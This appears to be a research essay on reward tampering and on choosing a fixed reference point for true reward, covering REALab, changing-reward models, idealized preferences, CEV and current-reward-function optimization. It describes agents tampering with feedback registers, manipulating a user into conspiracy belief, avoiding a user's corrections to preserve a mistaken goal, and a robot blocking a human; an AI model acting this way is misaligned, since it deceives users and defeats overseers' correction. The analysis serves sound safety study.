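# Choosing a fixed reference point for true reward when an agent can influence its source

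## How an agent can change the reward it is judged by

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by giving it a numerical reward after each action it takes in an environment. The agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. This works only as long as the rewards track what the designers wanted done. One way it can fail is reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that produces its rewards, so that they rise while the task goes undone.

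Research on this problem distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the true reward, by which its behaviour should be judged. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. If the agent rewrote its reward program to count rocks as diamonds, it would observe a high reward for delivering rocks, but its true reward would be negative.

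On the grid, the true reward is clear because the designer wrote down its formula. The true reward is harder to define when it comes from a person, because people are part of the world the agent acts on. An assistant that can change what its user wants can then collect reward for satisfying the new wants. Someone has to decide whether the user's old or new evaluation is the standard. A reference point is a rule that specifies whose evaluation, at what time and under what conditions, counts as the true reward.

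### Tampering as a gap between two signals

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward function that the agent cannot change. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) drops the last assumption. In its corrupt feedback model, the agent takes an action at each step and also sends a query k to whoever supplies the feedback, for instance a request to rate that action. The true feedback is d = δ(s, k), where s is the current state of the world. The agent never sees d directly. It sees c(s′, k, d), where s′ is the state that follows the action and c is a corruption function that represents everything that can go wrong on the way. If there is no corruption, c returns d unchanged.

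*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a training method for agents that can influence their feedback. It measures corruption as the difference between the true and the observed feedback, which gives a simple definition of tampering.

REALab is a simulated 3D world in which feedback reaches the agent only through registers, objects whose position encodes a number. One kind of register is a pair of blocks, and the distance between them along one axis is the reward. The agent can pick up the blocks like anything else in the room. In one task, small apples were worth 1 point and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. An agent trained on the register's reading ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and moved them. The experimenters could detect this physical tampering by comparing the value written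 to a register with the value the agent later read from it, and the discrepancy was large.

The weak point is the state s, because the agent can change it. Kumar and colleagues' running example is an automated personal assistant, for which the state of the world includes the user. They imagine an assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games, which makes the user's preferences easier to predict and so easier to satisfy. Suppose the designer has set δ to the user's satisfaction as measured in the current state, which is the ordinary way to build such a system. Once the assistant has changed s so that the user loves addictive games, δ(s, k) is high for the next game. The user reports this sincerely, and c passes the report on unaltered. True and observed feedback agree at every step, so the gap stays at zero and the definition misses the behavior it was supposed to catch.

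Kumar and colleagues avoid this result by stipulation. In the assistant example, they define the true reward by the user's "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation" and assign every departure from those preferences to the corruption function c. This restores the gap, but the stipulation is itself a choice of reference point, and the model doesn't specify how to make it. The model also assumes that the agent's designer knows the true reward and that the agent can never influence it. Both assumptions hold in the apple task because the simulator keeps the score, but nobody has a record of a user's idealized preferences to compare with the user's ratings.

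### A person whose evaluations move

To state the difficulty precisely one needs notation in which the person can change separately from the rest of the world. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, supply it with what they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. They add a variable θ, the person's evaluative state, which covers anything about the person that affects how they score outcomes: preferences, beliefs, mood. Each θ comes with its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule has the form

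T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t),

so that an action a_t taken at step t moves the world from s_t to s_{t+1} and may also move the person from θ_t to θ_{t+1}. The same event can now get different scores from R_θ and R_θ′. Before anyone can say which behaviour is best, they must say which θ scores each step.

Carroll and colleagues found that folding θ into the state and writing a single reward function that depends on it does not avoid the choice. The combined function still has to produce one number from θ_t and θ_{t+1}, which may assign different rewards to the step between them. The most natural method is to score each step by the person's state at that step. This is a substantive choice with its own consequences, and any other method is also a choice.

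In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob uses an AI system that can either expose him to conspiracy content or do nothing. Exposure puts him in the evaluative state θ_influenced, in which he is a conspiracy theorist. If the system does nothing, he returns to or remains in θ_natural. Natural Bob never wants to see the content, even at times when he might have become a believer. Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he has stopped believing. Exposure scores −100 by the natural evaluation and +100 by the influenced one. The payoffs for doing nothing are taken from another of their examples with the same mathematical structure, in which an AI trainer can nudge a tired woman named Diana to work out.

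| Action at a step | Score by R_natural | Score by R_influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Expose Bob to conspiracy content | −100 | 100 |

Over three steps, natural Bob would score constant exposure at −300 and constant inaction at 30, while influenced Bob would score them at 300 and −300. No policy is best under both reward functions, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

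Now suppose Bob starts out natural and his state at each step determines how that step is scored. Constant inaction earns 10 per step, or 10H over H steps. Constant exposure earns −100 on the first step, because Bob is still natural when he receives it, and +100 on every later step, totalling 100H − 200. Inaction earns more over one step (10 against −100) and two steps (20 against 0), but exposure earns more over three (100 against 30). Mixed strategies do no better, so for three or more steps the optimal policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

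Using the same figures, suppose that Bob's ratings reach the system undistorted, and that the true reward is either what he thinks at the time or his natural evaluation. On the first step he rates the exposure at −100, which is its true value by both standards, so the step that actually changes him produces no gap. On the second step he rates exposure at +100. The gap is still zero if the standard is what he thinks at the time, but it is 200 if the standard is his natural evaluation. The ratings and the channel are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the reference point.

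The premise of the example is realistic enough. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from three pre-registered experiments with 2,724 Americans. The experiments didn't test whether training would give a deployed system a reason to change people's beliefs, and the evidence for that here is theoretical. Carroll and colleagues prove a result for cases with two evaluative states, deterministic transitions and irreversible change in the person. If the average reward per step after the change exceeds the best average available without it, scoring each step by the person's current state makes influence optimal once the horizon is long enough. Bob falls just outside the theorem because he reverts when the system stops, but the arithmetic is much the same, with 100 a step under influence against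 10 without it.

Someone who believes each moment should be scored by the person living through it could accept that, if the numbers are right, Bob really is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that this conclusion needs two contested assumptions, that rewards add up over time and that a point awarded by one version of Bob is worth the same as a point awarded by another. Natural Bob could object by making his penalty grow with the horizon until exposure no longer gives the higher total. Influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could continue this way indefinitely. I think the reply shows that the ratings alone cannot determine how one Bob's points compare with the other's, so a defender of moment-by-moment scoring has to base that comparison on something else.

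Shortening the horizon would work in Bob's case, since a system that plans only one or two steps ahead would leave him alone, but the fix does not generalize. Clickbait increases engagement immediately and reduces the user's trust later, so a system with a one-step horizon will serve it, while one with a longer horizon may not.

### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

Causal influence diagrams can be used to find such incentives without computing the best policy. In these graphs, square decision nodes stand for the agent's actions, diamond utility nodes for the rewards it maximizes, and round chance nodes for everything else. A solid arrow means that one variable may causally affect another, while a dotted arrow into a decision node marks information the agent has when it chooses. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to more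 reward. As Everitt and colleagues explain, this requires a directed path from an action through the variable to a reward. In Bob's case, the path runs from the first action to θ_1, his state at the next step, and then to the reward for that step, because θ_1 is used to score it. If the step were instead scored by an evaluation the agent cannot affect, the arrow from θ_1 to the reward would disappear, and so would the incentive.

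With this rule, a diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but never that one is present, because an arrow means only that a dependence is possible. A person's evaluative state can also affect the reward indirectly, by changing what they do and therefore the state of the world. Bob's example has only one state of the world, so this can't happen there, but it could in most applications.

Removing the incentive to influence a person does not guarantee that the agent will leave them unchanged. Carroll and colleagues describe an agent rewarded purely for behaving at random, which may change people's preferences even though it has no use for doing so. They therefore use a broader definition of an incentive for influence that includes such side effects. They compare how the person's evaluative states change under the agent's policy with natural drift, which is how those states would have changed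 had the agent stayed inactive. An objective creates an incentive for influence if the two differ under every optimal policy. This definition is harder to check from a diagram than the narrower one, but it is closer to what the user would care about.

### What a reference point has to do

A usable reference point has to stay fixed whatever the agent does. Bob's case shows why. If an agent can change the standard it is judged by, it will sooner or later be rewarded for doing so.

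The reference point also has to be knowable, at least approximately, because someone must compute a reward from it. Carroll and colleagues point out that existing techniques for learning a reward function from human feedback also pick up biases, passing moods and false beliefs, and may infer from a person's clicks that the person prefers clickbait. Even a person's current evaluation is hard to infer accurately, and one they held in the past, or would hold under other circumstances, is harder.

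The remaining condition is in tension with the requirement that the reference point be fixed. People change their minds for good reasons, and some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, exist to help them do so. A standard that treated every such change as damage would forbid these systems from doing their job. Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's. When tired, she rates a nudge to exercise at −100, and once energized, she rates it at +100. Many people who would object to what the system does to Bob would approve of the nudge, or at least hesitate to object to it. A rule based only on the payoffs and transitions must treat the two cases the same, so whatever makes one change of mind legitimate and the other not has to come from outside the model.

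Researchers have proposed several fixed reference points for true reward: the person's idealized preferences, their initial preferences, the preferences they would have had without the agent, and the output of a learning process that the agent cannot steer.

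## Idealized preferences as the reference, from the 1980s to today

Kumar and colleagues scored their imagined assistant by its user's idealized preferences, meaning what the user would want if better informed, more rational or more reflective. They borrowed the idea from moral philosophers, who had developed it to explain what makes a life go well for the person living it. Getting what they want doesn't always make someone's life go better, because people are often mistaken about their options. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that the two are incompatible. Another person has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Informed desires match what is good for the person in both cases, and they are still the person's own.

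### The fully informed adviser

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, "cognitive psychotherapy", his name for confronting desires with relevant information. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Brandt calls a desire irrational if it cannot survive alongside clear and repeated judgments about established facts. For example, if a man carries a coin because he thinks it brings him luck, his desire for the coin is irrational if he would lose it once he had fully absorbed that the coin doesn't bring him luck.

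What is good for a person can differ from what an informed version of her would want, because being informed can change what she needs. A lost tourist needs a map, but a version of her who knows every street has no use for one. Concluding from this that a map wouldn't help the tourist would be a mistake of the kind philosophers call the conditional fallacy.

Peter Railton designed his account in "Moral Realism" (1986) to avoid this problem, according to the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), which quotes the key passage. Railton imagines giving an actual individual, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of the facts, including those about his own psychology and history, and calls the result A+. We then ask A+ what "he would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's actual circumstances. The tourist's informed self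 would want her to want a map. In another 1986 paper, which Loeb (1995) quotes, Railton adds that the informed self must be free of cognitive error and of lapses in choosing means to his ends.

Rosati (1995) named such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts. She notes that they need refining, because an informed person may want things that aren't part of her own good. For example, someone might want to give away most of her savings after full reflection. A designer who uses idealized preferences as the reference point has to decide whether an assistant should serve its user's well-being or everything she would want on reflection, because the gift would be scored differently under each standard.

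These accounts have one clear advantage over the ratings in the Bob and Diana examples, where identical payoffs left no way to tell the conspiracy content from the nudge to exercise. An ideal adviser can condemn the influence on Bob because his informed self knows that the conspiracy theories are false. It can approve the nudge because Diana's informed self knows how she will feel once she starts exercising, though she might also know that she needs the sleep, which would count against the nudge.

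### Comparing lives from a single viewpoint

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argued that the whole approach is unworkable. Some facts about a life may be available only to someone who has lived it, so an adviser comparing many possible lives would have to live them all. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the two ways Sobel considers for doing this. On the serial model, the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them. After a few dozen, he is too worldly to find out what a sheltered life is like for someone who has known nothing else. On the amnesia model, he forgets each life before beginning the next, and the memories return at the end. He has then experienced every life properly, but he is left with verdicts from people of different tastes and values and no neutral position from which to reconcile them.

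Norlin (1995), in *Review of Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, summarizes a related argument by Rosati. Unlike choosing licorice ice cream over peach, choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness changes the chooser's tastes, because the chooser is deciding whether to cultivate certain sensibilities or suppress them. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that they would have no independent personality left from which to prefer one.

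Critics have found gaps in both arguments. Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that an ideal adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Gwern replies that Sobel's reasoning requires an adviser who never errs, and that an agent following almost any moral theory will face questions it may get wrong. Gwern also reports two answers from graduate theses of 2006. Stephen Campbell defends a ranking built from pairwise comparisons, which can be accurate without being perfectly precise, like a person's ranking of ice cream flavours. Anton Tupa denies that the adviser has to take up the viewpoint of each life, since factual knowledge about a life could be enough to assess it.

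Campbell's answer seems sufficient for a theory of well-being, which can allow for a few lives that nobody can rank. It works less well for a reference point, because an agent has to pick a policy even where the adviser has no view, and it must then choose on some basis other than the person's idealized preferences.

Another possible solution is to require less information. Rosati herself speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and knows the available information, and Norlin thinks she might accept an account based on what a person is capable of knowing. This probably answers the argument about comparing lives, but an AI system helps determine what information is available to a person. If the true reward is what Bob would want given the information within his reach, a system that fills his feed with conspiracy content and buries the rebuttals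 has changed the standard by which it is judged. Requiring full information causes the philosophical problem, but it also prevents the agent from choosing what the adviser knows.

### Advice from a stranger

Rosati also argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that her ideal adviser may care about other things. Norlin's example is a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must have empathy to grasp how this feels to the friends, and so may want her to stop. If she has no empathy herself, the advice may move her no more than an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate would move someone who hates it. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* identifies the same intuition behind desire-based theories in general, namely that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own.

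Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motivations include her ideals about what kind of person to be. If the tactless friend wishes she were kinder, an empathetic adviser represents a motivation she already has. The reply fails if she has no such wish, because the adviser's empathy is then foreign to her motivations.

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks the more basic question of why informed desires should have more authority than actual ones. It is hard to see why they should, he argues, unless there is an independent truth for better desires to track. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time that the watch may fail to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to fix it. Enoch argues that someone who grounds a person's good in her desires is in the same position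 as the owner of such a watch.

Despite his earlier attack on full information, Sobel defends idealization on the grounds that a desire deserves authority when the person knows what she is desiring. For example, someone finding out which ice cream she likes best would cleanse her palate between flavours and avoid tasting straight after brushing her teeth, and she could do this without any view about which flavour she ought to prefer. Enoch contested this defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Even if Sobel is right, his rationale covers only an accurate understanding of the options. It doesn't obviously justify a designer in also making the imagined person kinder or wiser, which would require a separate view about which changes are improvements.

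### Extrapolated volition and long reflection

Yudkowsky (2004) included those further changes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where he asked what goal to give a superintelligence. His first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. Working it out takes one step, because a Fred who knew where the diamond was would differ so little from the real one.

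Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to humankind. It is what people would wish if "we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It counts only wishes on which the extrapolations converge and which support rather than interfere with one another. People's own wishes also determine how their volition is extrapolated and interpreted. Agreement depends on strength as well as numbers, so a strong, consistent preference held by 10% of humanity could counter a weak, muddled preference held by 60%.

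The part about being the people we wish we were involves changing much more than what we know. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred actually hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky extrapolates a Fred who has outgrown his hatred, finds that he would be horrified by the plan, and leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

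Yudkowsky intended CEV as a starting procedure for finding out what humanity would prefer to run in its place, not as a description of the ideal society. He chose this approach because the programmers might be wrong about morality. He pointed to slavery as a practice that once seemed normal, and expected later generations to be appalled by something we now accept. Extrapolating people's moral growth might correct the programmers' mistakes, which a list of principles they fixed in advance would preserve.

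He also proposed three measures of how much to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability in the result. Muddle is inconsistency, as when a person would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, instead of guessing.

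Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried to make a target of this kind mathematically precise. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, takes the term in his title from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It refers to specifying a goal through a procedure that would identify it. In Christiano's version, the procedure is a hypothetical person's very long deliberation, and the AI's goal is whatever that deliberation would produce, even though nobody ever carries it out. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* has a compact form of the same idea. The utility U(w) of a possible world w is how good the author would judge w to be after idealized reflection, and the AI should choose the action a with the highest expected utility

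E[U(w) | do(a)],

where do(a) means that the AI takes action a. Christiano did not consider his version an adequate solution to the control problem. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

### Whether the agent can still move the target

An idealization is a function that maps a person's starting evaluative state θ to an idealized evaluative state I(θ). Whether I(θ) stays fixed depends on which starting state is used and on what happens during the reflection.

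The simplest choice is to score each step by I(θ_t), the idealized version of the person as she is at that step. An agent that can change θ_t can then change the standard, unless every state it could put her in leads to the same ideal. That condition may sometimes hold. For example, if natural and influenced Bob differ only in a false belief, full information removes the difference, and the agent gains nothing by deceiving him. This improves on scoring each step by what Bob thinks at the time.

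Influence that works through tastes and attachments is harder to undo. Suppose that full information ends Bob's belief in the conspiracies but leaves him with a taste for the content, which his idealized self rates at 20 a step instead of 100. The other payoffs are still −100 for the first exposure and 10 a step for inaction in the natural state. Constant exposure over H steps then earns 20(H − 1) − 100, and constant inaction earns 10H. Exposure earns more from thirteen steps on (140 against 130), compared with three steps under Bob's unidealized ratings. This partial correction delays the incentive to expose Bob but doesn't remove it. Inaction earns more at every horizon only if idealization cuts his rating of the content to 10 a step or less.

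There is also little reason to expect all starting points to converge. Yudkowsky thinks that different futures of the same Fred, after years of education, would probably design different AIs. He also thinks it quite unlikely that everyone who reflects for long enough would arrive at one grand moral theory. If he is right, an agent that controls the starting point has some control over the ideal.

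A designer can prevent this by idealizing from a fixed date and scoring every step by I(θ_0), where θ_0 is the user's state when the agent starts. Nothing the agent does later can alter θ_0. But the designer still has to choose the date, because idealization does not supply it. If an earlier system has already made the user love addictive games, setting the date at today builds that influence into the standard. Setting it ten years ago avoids that influence but discards ten years of the user's experience, except what the idealization can reconstruct.

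The date also doesn't settle what happens during the extrapolation. Yudkowsky insists that the extrapolation must include people's effects on one another, since nobody grows up in isolation. But if there is a superintelligence, it will also affect how people grow up. He recognized that CEV depends on what people will value in the future, while its output is one of the main forces shaping that future, and he was still working out how to prevent an infinite recursion. A modeller could leave the system out of the imagined future, but how the person would have developed without the agent is a separate reference point with its own difficulties.

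Christiano's hypothetical deliberation offers more protection, because the agent can't act on a person who exists only in a definition. The protection holds as long as nothing in the deliberation depends on what the agent does. If the hypothetical person built a copy of the agent and asked it for advice, or tried to predict the agent's choices and adjusted her answer to them, how the agent chooses would again affect its goal.

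Actual assistants are more likely to take part in the reflection, by asking questions, supplying facts and suggesting considerations. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how a capable agent in that role could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired or alert, and use leading questions or ambiguous terms. Its best example is the trolley problem, where people respond differently to diverting a train onto one person with a lever and to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally quite similar. An agent aiming for a certain answer can pick the case that produces it. None of these methods requires lying, so requiring the agent to tell the truth would not prevent them.

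When the agent takes part in the reflection, the ideal has the form I(θ_0, π), where π is the agent's policy, so fixing the starting date no longer fixes the ideal. The designer also needs a rule that selects one course of reflection among those the agent could bring about. The rule could select the reflection the person would have had without the agent, or the result of a learning process that the agent cannot steer. In either case, this rule keeps the target fixed, and idealization only adds information and thought.

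A proposal for personalized AI advisers shows how hard such a rule would be to enforce. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) offers a loose blueprint that should rule out interference by third parties if developers follow it. He treats whether companies and states would comply as a separate question, and concedes that it is tricky to verify that a "personalized" adviser does not covertly promote someone else's values. A user who has reflected with such an adviser for months would have the same trouble telling whose values had shaped her conclusions.

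### Serving the ideal self

Suppose that someone solves these problems and identifies the right ideal state, θ*. The natural objective is then to maximize

E[Σ R_θ*(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})],

the expected total reward with every step scored by θ*. Carroll and colleagues call this the privileged-reward objective, and they give CEV and methods that correct for cognitive biases as examples. They see nothing wrong with it provided that the chosen reward function leads to good behaviour. The hard part is choosing one, which takes a moral judgment.

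Although θ* is fixed and the agent has nothing to gain by altering it, the objective can also lead the agent to move the actual person away from θ*. The outcomes that θ* rates highest may change the person who lives through them, as in Derek Parfit's example of a man who would come to dislike the poet's life he had longed for. A woman's ideal self might want her to spend ten years nursing a sick parent, and the work might leave her bitter and closed to other people. Each year of nursing would score well by θ*, while she came to resemble θ* less. If the designer also wants her to become more like her ideal self, the objective needs a separate term for that.

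Carroll and colleagues restrict their analysis to evaluative states that a person could reach, and they acknowledge that the states people aspire to may be unreachable. The state of an adviser with full information about every possible life is surely one of these, so nobody can check an estimate of θ* by bringing the person to that state and asking her. A designer could test an assistant's predictions of what a user would say after a week of reading, but success would be weak evidence that the assistant can also predict what she would want after unlimited reflection.

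Because the prediction can't be checked, this standard is most dangerous when a person says no. Suppose a patient has read the evidence about an operation, discussed it with her doctor and declined. A system that predicts her ideal self would consent scores higher if she has the operation, so it has a reason to wear down her refusal. Yudkowsky saw this danger when people do the extrapolating. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too fond of interfering with others for their own good. But he thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence. In his view, a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous and then grants it because Fred insists hasn't helped Fred.

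Yudkowsky did propose safeguards. Distant extrapolated selves should find it much easier to veto an action than to demand one, and the system should require more agreement to steer people toward a particular future than to rule one out. These rules would give the patient some protection, since the operation is an outcome the system is trying to bring about. But while revising the essay, Yudkowsky moved the rules about influence out of the core of the proposal and left open whether the initial procedure should include them. Without them, the patient's refusal counts only if her ideal self would want the system to respect it. Many people's ideal selves probably would, but her protection then depends on the system's prediction about her ideal self, which neither she nor her doctor can check.

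The standard also gives bad results in small matters. The man with the lucky coin would like his assistant to help him find it when he loses it. His desire fails Brandt's test because it wouldn't survive exposure to the facts, so an assistant that serves only his rational desires gets no reward for looking. Railton's adviser does better here, because he can see that the actual man feels calmer with the coin and can want him to have it. But an adviser who considered that comfort childish would let the coin stay lost. The same problem arises with bad television and many other harmless pleasures that a more reflective person might give up. Yudkowsky's answer for CEV was that it should set a few background rules for the world and leave the details of individual lives alone. This is of little use to the designer of a personal assistant, which spends most of its time on those details.

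## Keeping the initial reward function fixed, from 2007

A designer who cannot work out what a person's ideal self would want can instead use the reward function in force when the agent starts work. If the agent scores every later outcome by that function, nothing it does can change the standard. Computer scientists first developed this idea for programs that can rewrite their own code, but it also applies to assistants that learn what their users want.

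### Scoring the future by the present function

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself. The machine searches for mathematical proofs and replaces its code only after proving that the replacement leads to higher utility than leaving the code alone. Utility is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

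A program with this much freedom could also rewrite its utility function. If it judged the rewrite by the new function, it could adopt a function that gives everything the top score and count that as an improvement. The rule prevents this by making the program judge the rewrite by the old function. In an account for Serious Science, the machine's inventor explains that it makes its first change to itself only if the change is provably useful "in the sense of the present utility function". A machine that gave everything the top score would stop working for the things its present function rewards, so the present function gives that future a low score.

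Everitt and colleagues think that Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem, in a 2007 account of the machine, and they call his solution current-reward-function optimization. At step k, an ordinary agent chooses actions to maximize

Σ_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; Θ_t),

where S_t is the state of the world at step t, m is the last step, and Θ_t stands for the parameters of the reward function the agent will hold at step t. It can increase this sum by bringing about better states or by changing the parameters. Current-reward-function optimization replaces the sum with

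Σ_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; Θ_k).

The agent simulates where its actions would lead and scores each simulated state with the reward function it has at step k, whose parameters are Θ_k. Because Θ_k is already fixed when the agent acts, the agent cannot change the parameters it is using to choose.

Keeping the initial reward function fixed protects the function but not the information that goes into it. In Schmidhuber's typical example, utility is a sum of reward signals that reach the machine from outside. A machine maximizing that sum could leave the formula alone and take control of whatever sends the signals, and its present utility function would score this highly. The method therefore needs a function that scores the world itself, for example by counting the diamonds in a goal area. If the rewards come from a person, the function has to represent what the person values now, not the ratings they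 will give later.

The designer also has to decide how often to fix the function. An agent that fixes it once uses the first parameters, Θ_1, at every step. If someone later corrects the parameters, the agent keeps its old aim, and it has no reason to resist the correction, which doesn't affect what it maximizes. An agent that fixes the function again at every step uses the current parameters, Θ_k at step k. It adopts a corrected aim immediately, which is useful if the designer made a mistake, but it may have a reason to prevent the correction. Everitt and colleagues analyze agents of this second type.

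### Two agents in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

To study correction, Everitt and colleagues add a user and two special tiles to their grid of rocks and diamonds. The tiles hold the reward parameters, so the reward at step t is

R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area).

The reward function has one parameter for diamonds and one for rocks. Each is either +1 or −1 and flips when the agent steps on that parameter's tile. The designer wants diamonds, but the agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, who stands in its path, the user sets the parameters to their correct values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. An ordinary agent that maximizes its observed reward sets both parameters to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

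An agent that re-fixes its reward function at every step may contradict itself. It could spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then spend several more pushing them out. Everitt and colleagues call this behaviour time-inconsistent. How the agent responds depends on whether it accounts for the coming change of aim when it plans.

If the agent accounts for how a parameter change would alter its later actions, it predicts that meeting the user would make it collect diamonds. Its present reward function rewards rocks, so the agent gives that future a low score. It therefore avoids the user and the parameter tiles and gathers rocks. The parameters matter to it because its later actions determine which states its present function scores. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents will want to preserve their goals for this reason.

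The other variant chooses each action as if it would keep its present reward function to the end. It plans to collect rocks, takes the direct route and meets the user. At the next step it plans with the corrected function and goes for the diamond. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same method in 2016 to design agents that people can safely interrupt.

The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. If each agent delivers every object its function rewards, the formula gives the following rewards per step.

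| Agent | Final parameters (diamond, rock) | Objects delivered | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes observed reward | +1, +1 | Diamond and both rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Plans for its change of aim | −1, +1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Ignores its change of aim | +1, −1 | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that protects its mistaken reward function gets less true reward than the agent that rewrites it. Everitt and colleagues also count walking around the user as tampering, because the designer was relying on the user to correct the function.

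The agent that ignores its change of aim is indifferent to correction. It meets the user only because the user stands in its way, and would have no reason to go to the user in a far corner. It also has no reason to protect a correct reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues therefore think the choice between the variants depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than letting the user make changes.

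The training algorithm may determine whether an agent plans for changes to its aim, without the designer noticing. SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, so its estimates can include the effects of a changed aim. Q-learning, another standard method, leaves those effects out because it assumes that the best known action will follow. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA naturally produce agents that plan for the change, while Q-learning naturally produces agents that ignore it.

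These conclusions assume that the reward function is private and state-based. A private function affects the world only through the agent's actions. A state-based function scores states of the world, and its scores don't depend on what the reward parameters will be. Under these two assumptions, an agent that ignores its change of aim has no instrumental reason to influence its function. For an agent that plans for the change, the function must also be uninformative, meaning that it provides no information about how the world will develop. The agent's only possible reason to influence the function is then to preserve it.

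Everitt and colleagues describe cases where the assumptions fail and an agent may change its reward function. If others can read the function, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's corrections reveal something about the world, an agent that plans for those corrections may change its reward function to see how the user reacts.

### From a program to a person

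For a personal assistant, the reward function has to come from the user. A designer can collect the user's choices or ratings, train a model to predict how the user would score any outcome, freeze the model, and train the assistant to maximize the scores it gives. Carroll and colleagues interpret this method as scoring every step by the user's evaluative state at the start, θ_0. The assistant's objective is then

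max_π E_π[Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})],

where π is the assistant's policy and H is the number of steps. This corresponds to fixing the function once. Carroll and colleagues present it as only one possible reading of the method. They don't apply it to the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons, because there people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

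The initial evaluation is much easier to determine than an idealized one because the user is present and can answer questions. The designer can check the model's predictions against the answers on the same day. The record is also easy to keep, although someone has to protect the file.

An assistant's behaviour can also change while the evaluation stays frozen. A user who wants an umbrella only when it rains has the same evaluation in any weather, and an assistant that models it well will act differently from day to day. Many apparent changes of preference are responses to new circumstances, which a sufficiently detailed model of θ_0 could cover. But the model would have to predict how the user, as they were at the start, would score situations they had never been in, and ratings of restaurants and films are little help in predicting how someone would want to be cared for after a stroke.

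### Lock-in

Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the current preferences of a user named Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. By his initial evaluation, the chatbot does well if it encourages those patterns, even if he would soon have questioned them. They call this reward lock-in. They adapted the term from a debate about whether advanced AI could entrench the values of entire societies, but apply it to one person using one system.

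An assistant might also act to prevent a change. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment based on the cooperative cooking video game *Overcooked*. A robot and a human share a kitchen, and each finished soup adds 25 points to their score. The human can put onions into pots or deliver soups, and a number θ between 0 and 1 represents how much they like each job. Their reward is the increase in the score, plus θ for each onion they put in a pot and 1 − θ for each soup they deliver. People come to like what they do, so each onion moves θ halfway towards 1 and each delivery moves it halfway towards 0.

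Suppose the human starts at θ = 0, caring about deliveries but not onions, and is about to drop an onion into a pot. Doing so would move θ to 1/2. The human would then care more about onions and might prefer a division of labour with fewer deliveries. The initial evaluation gives no bonus for onions and a full point for each delivery, so a robot that maximizes it has a reason to block the way to the pot, which would prevent the human from finding out that they might enjoy the other job.

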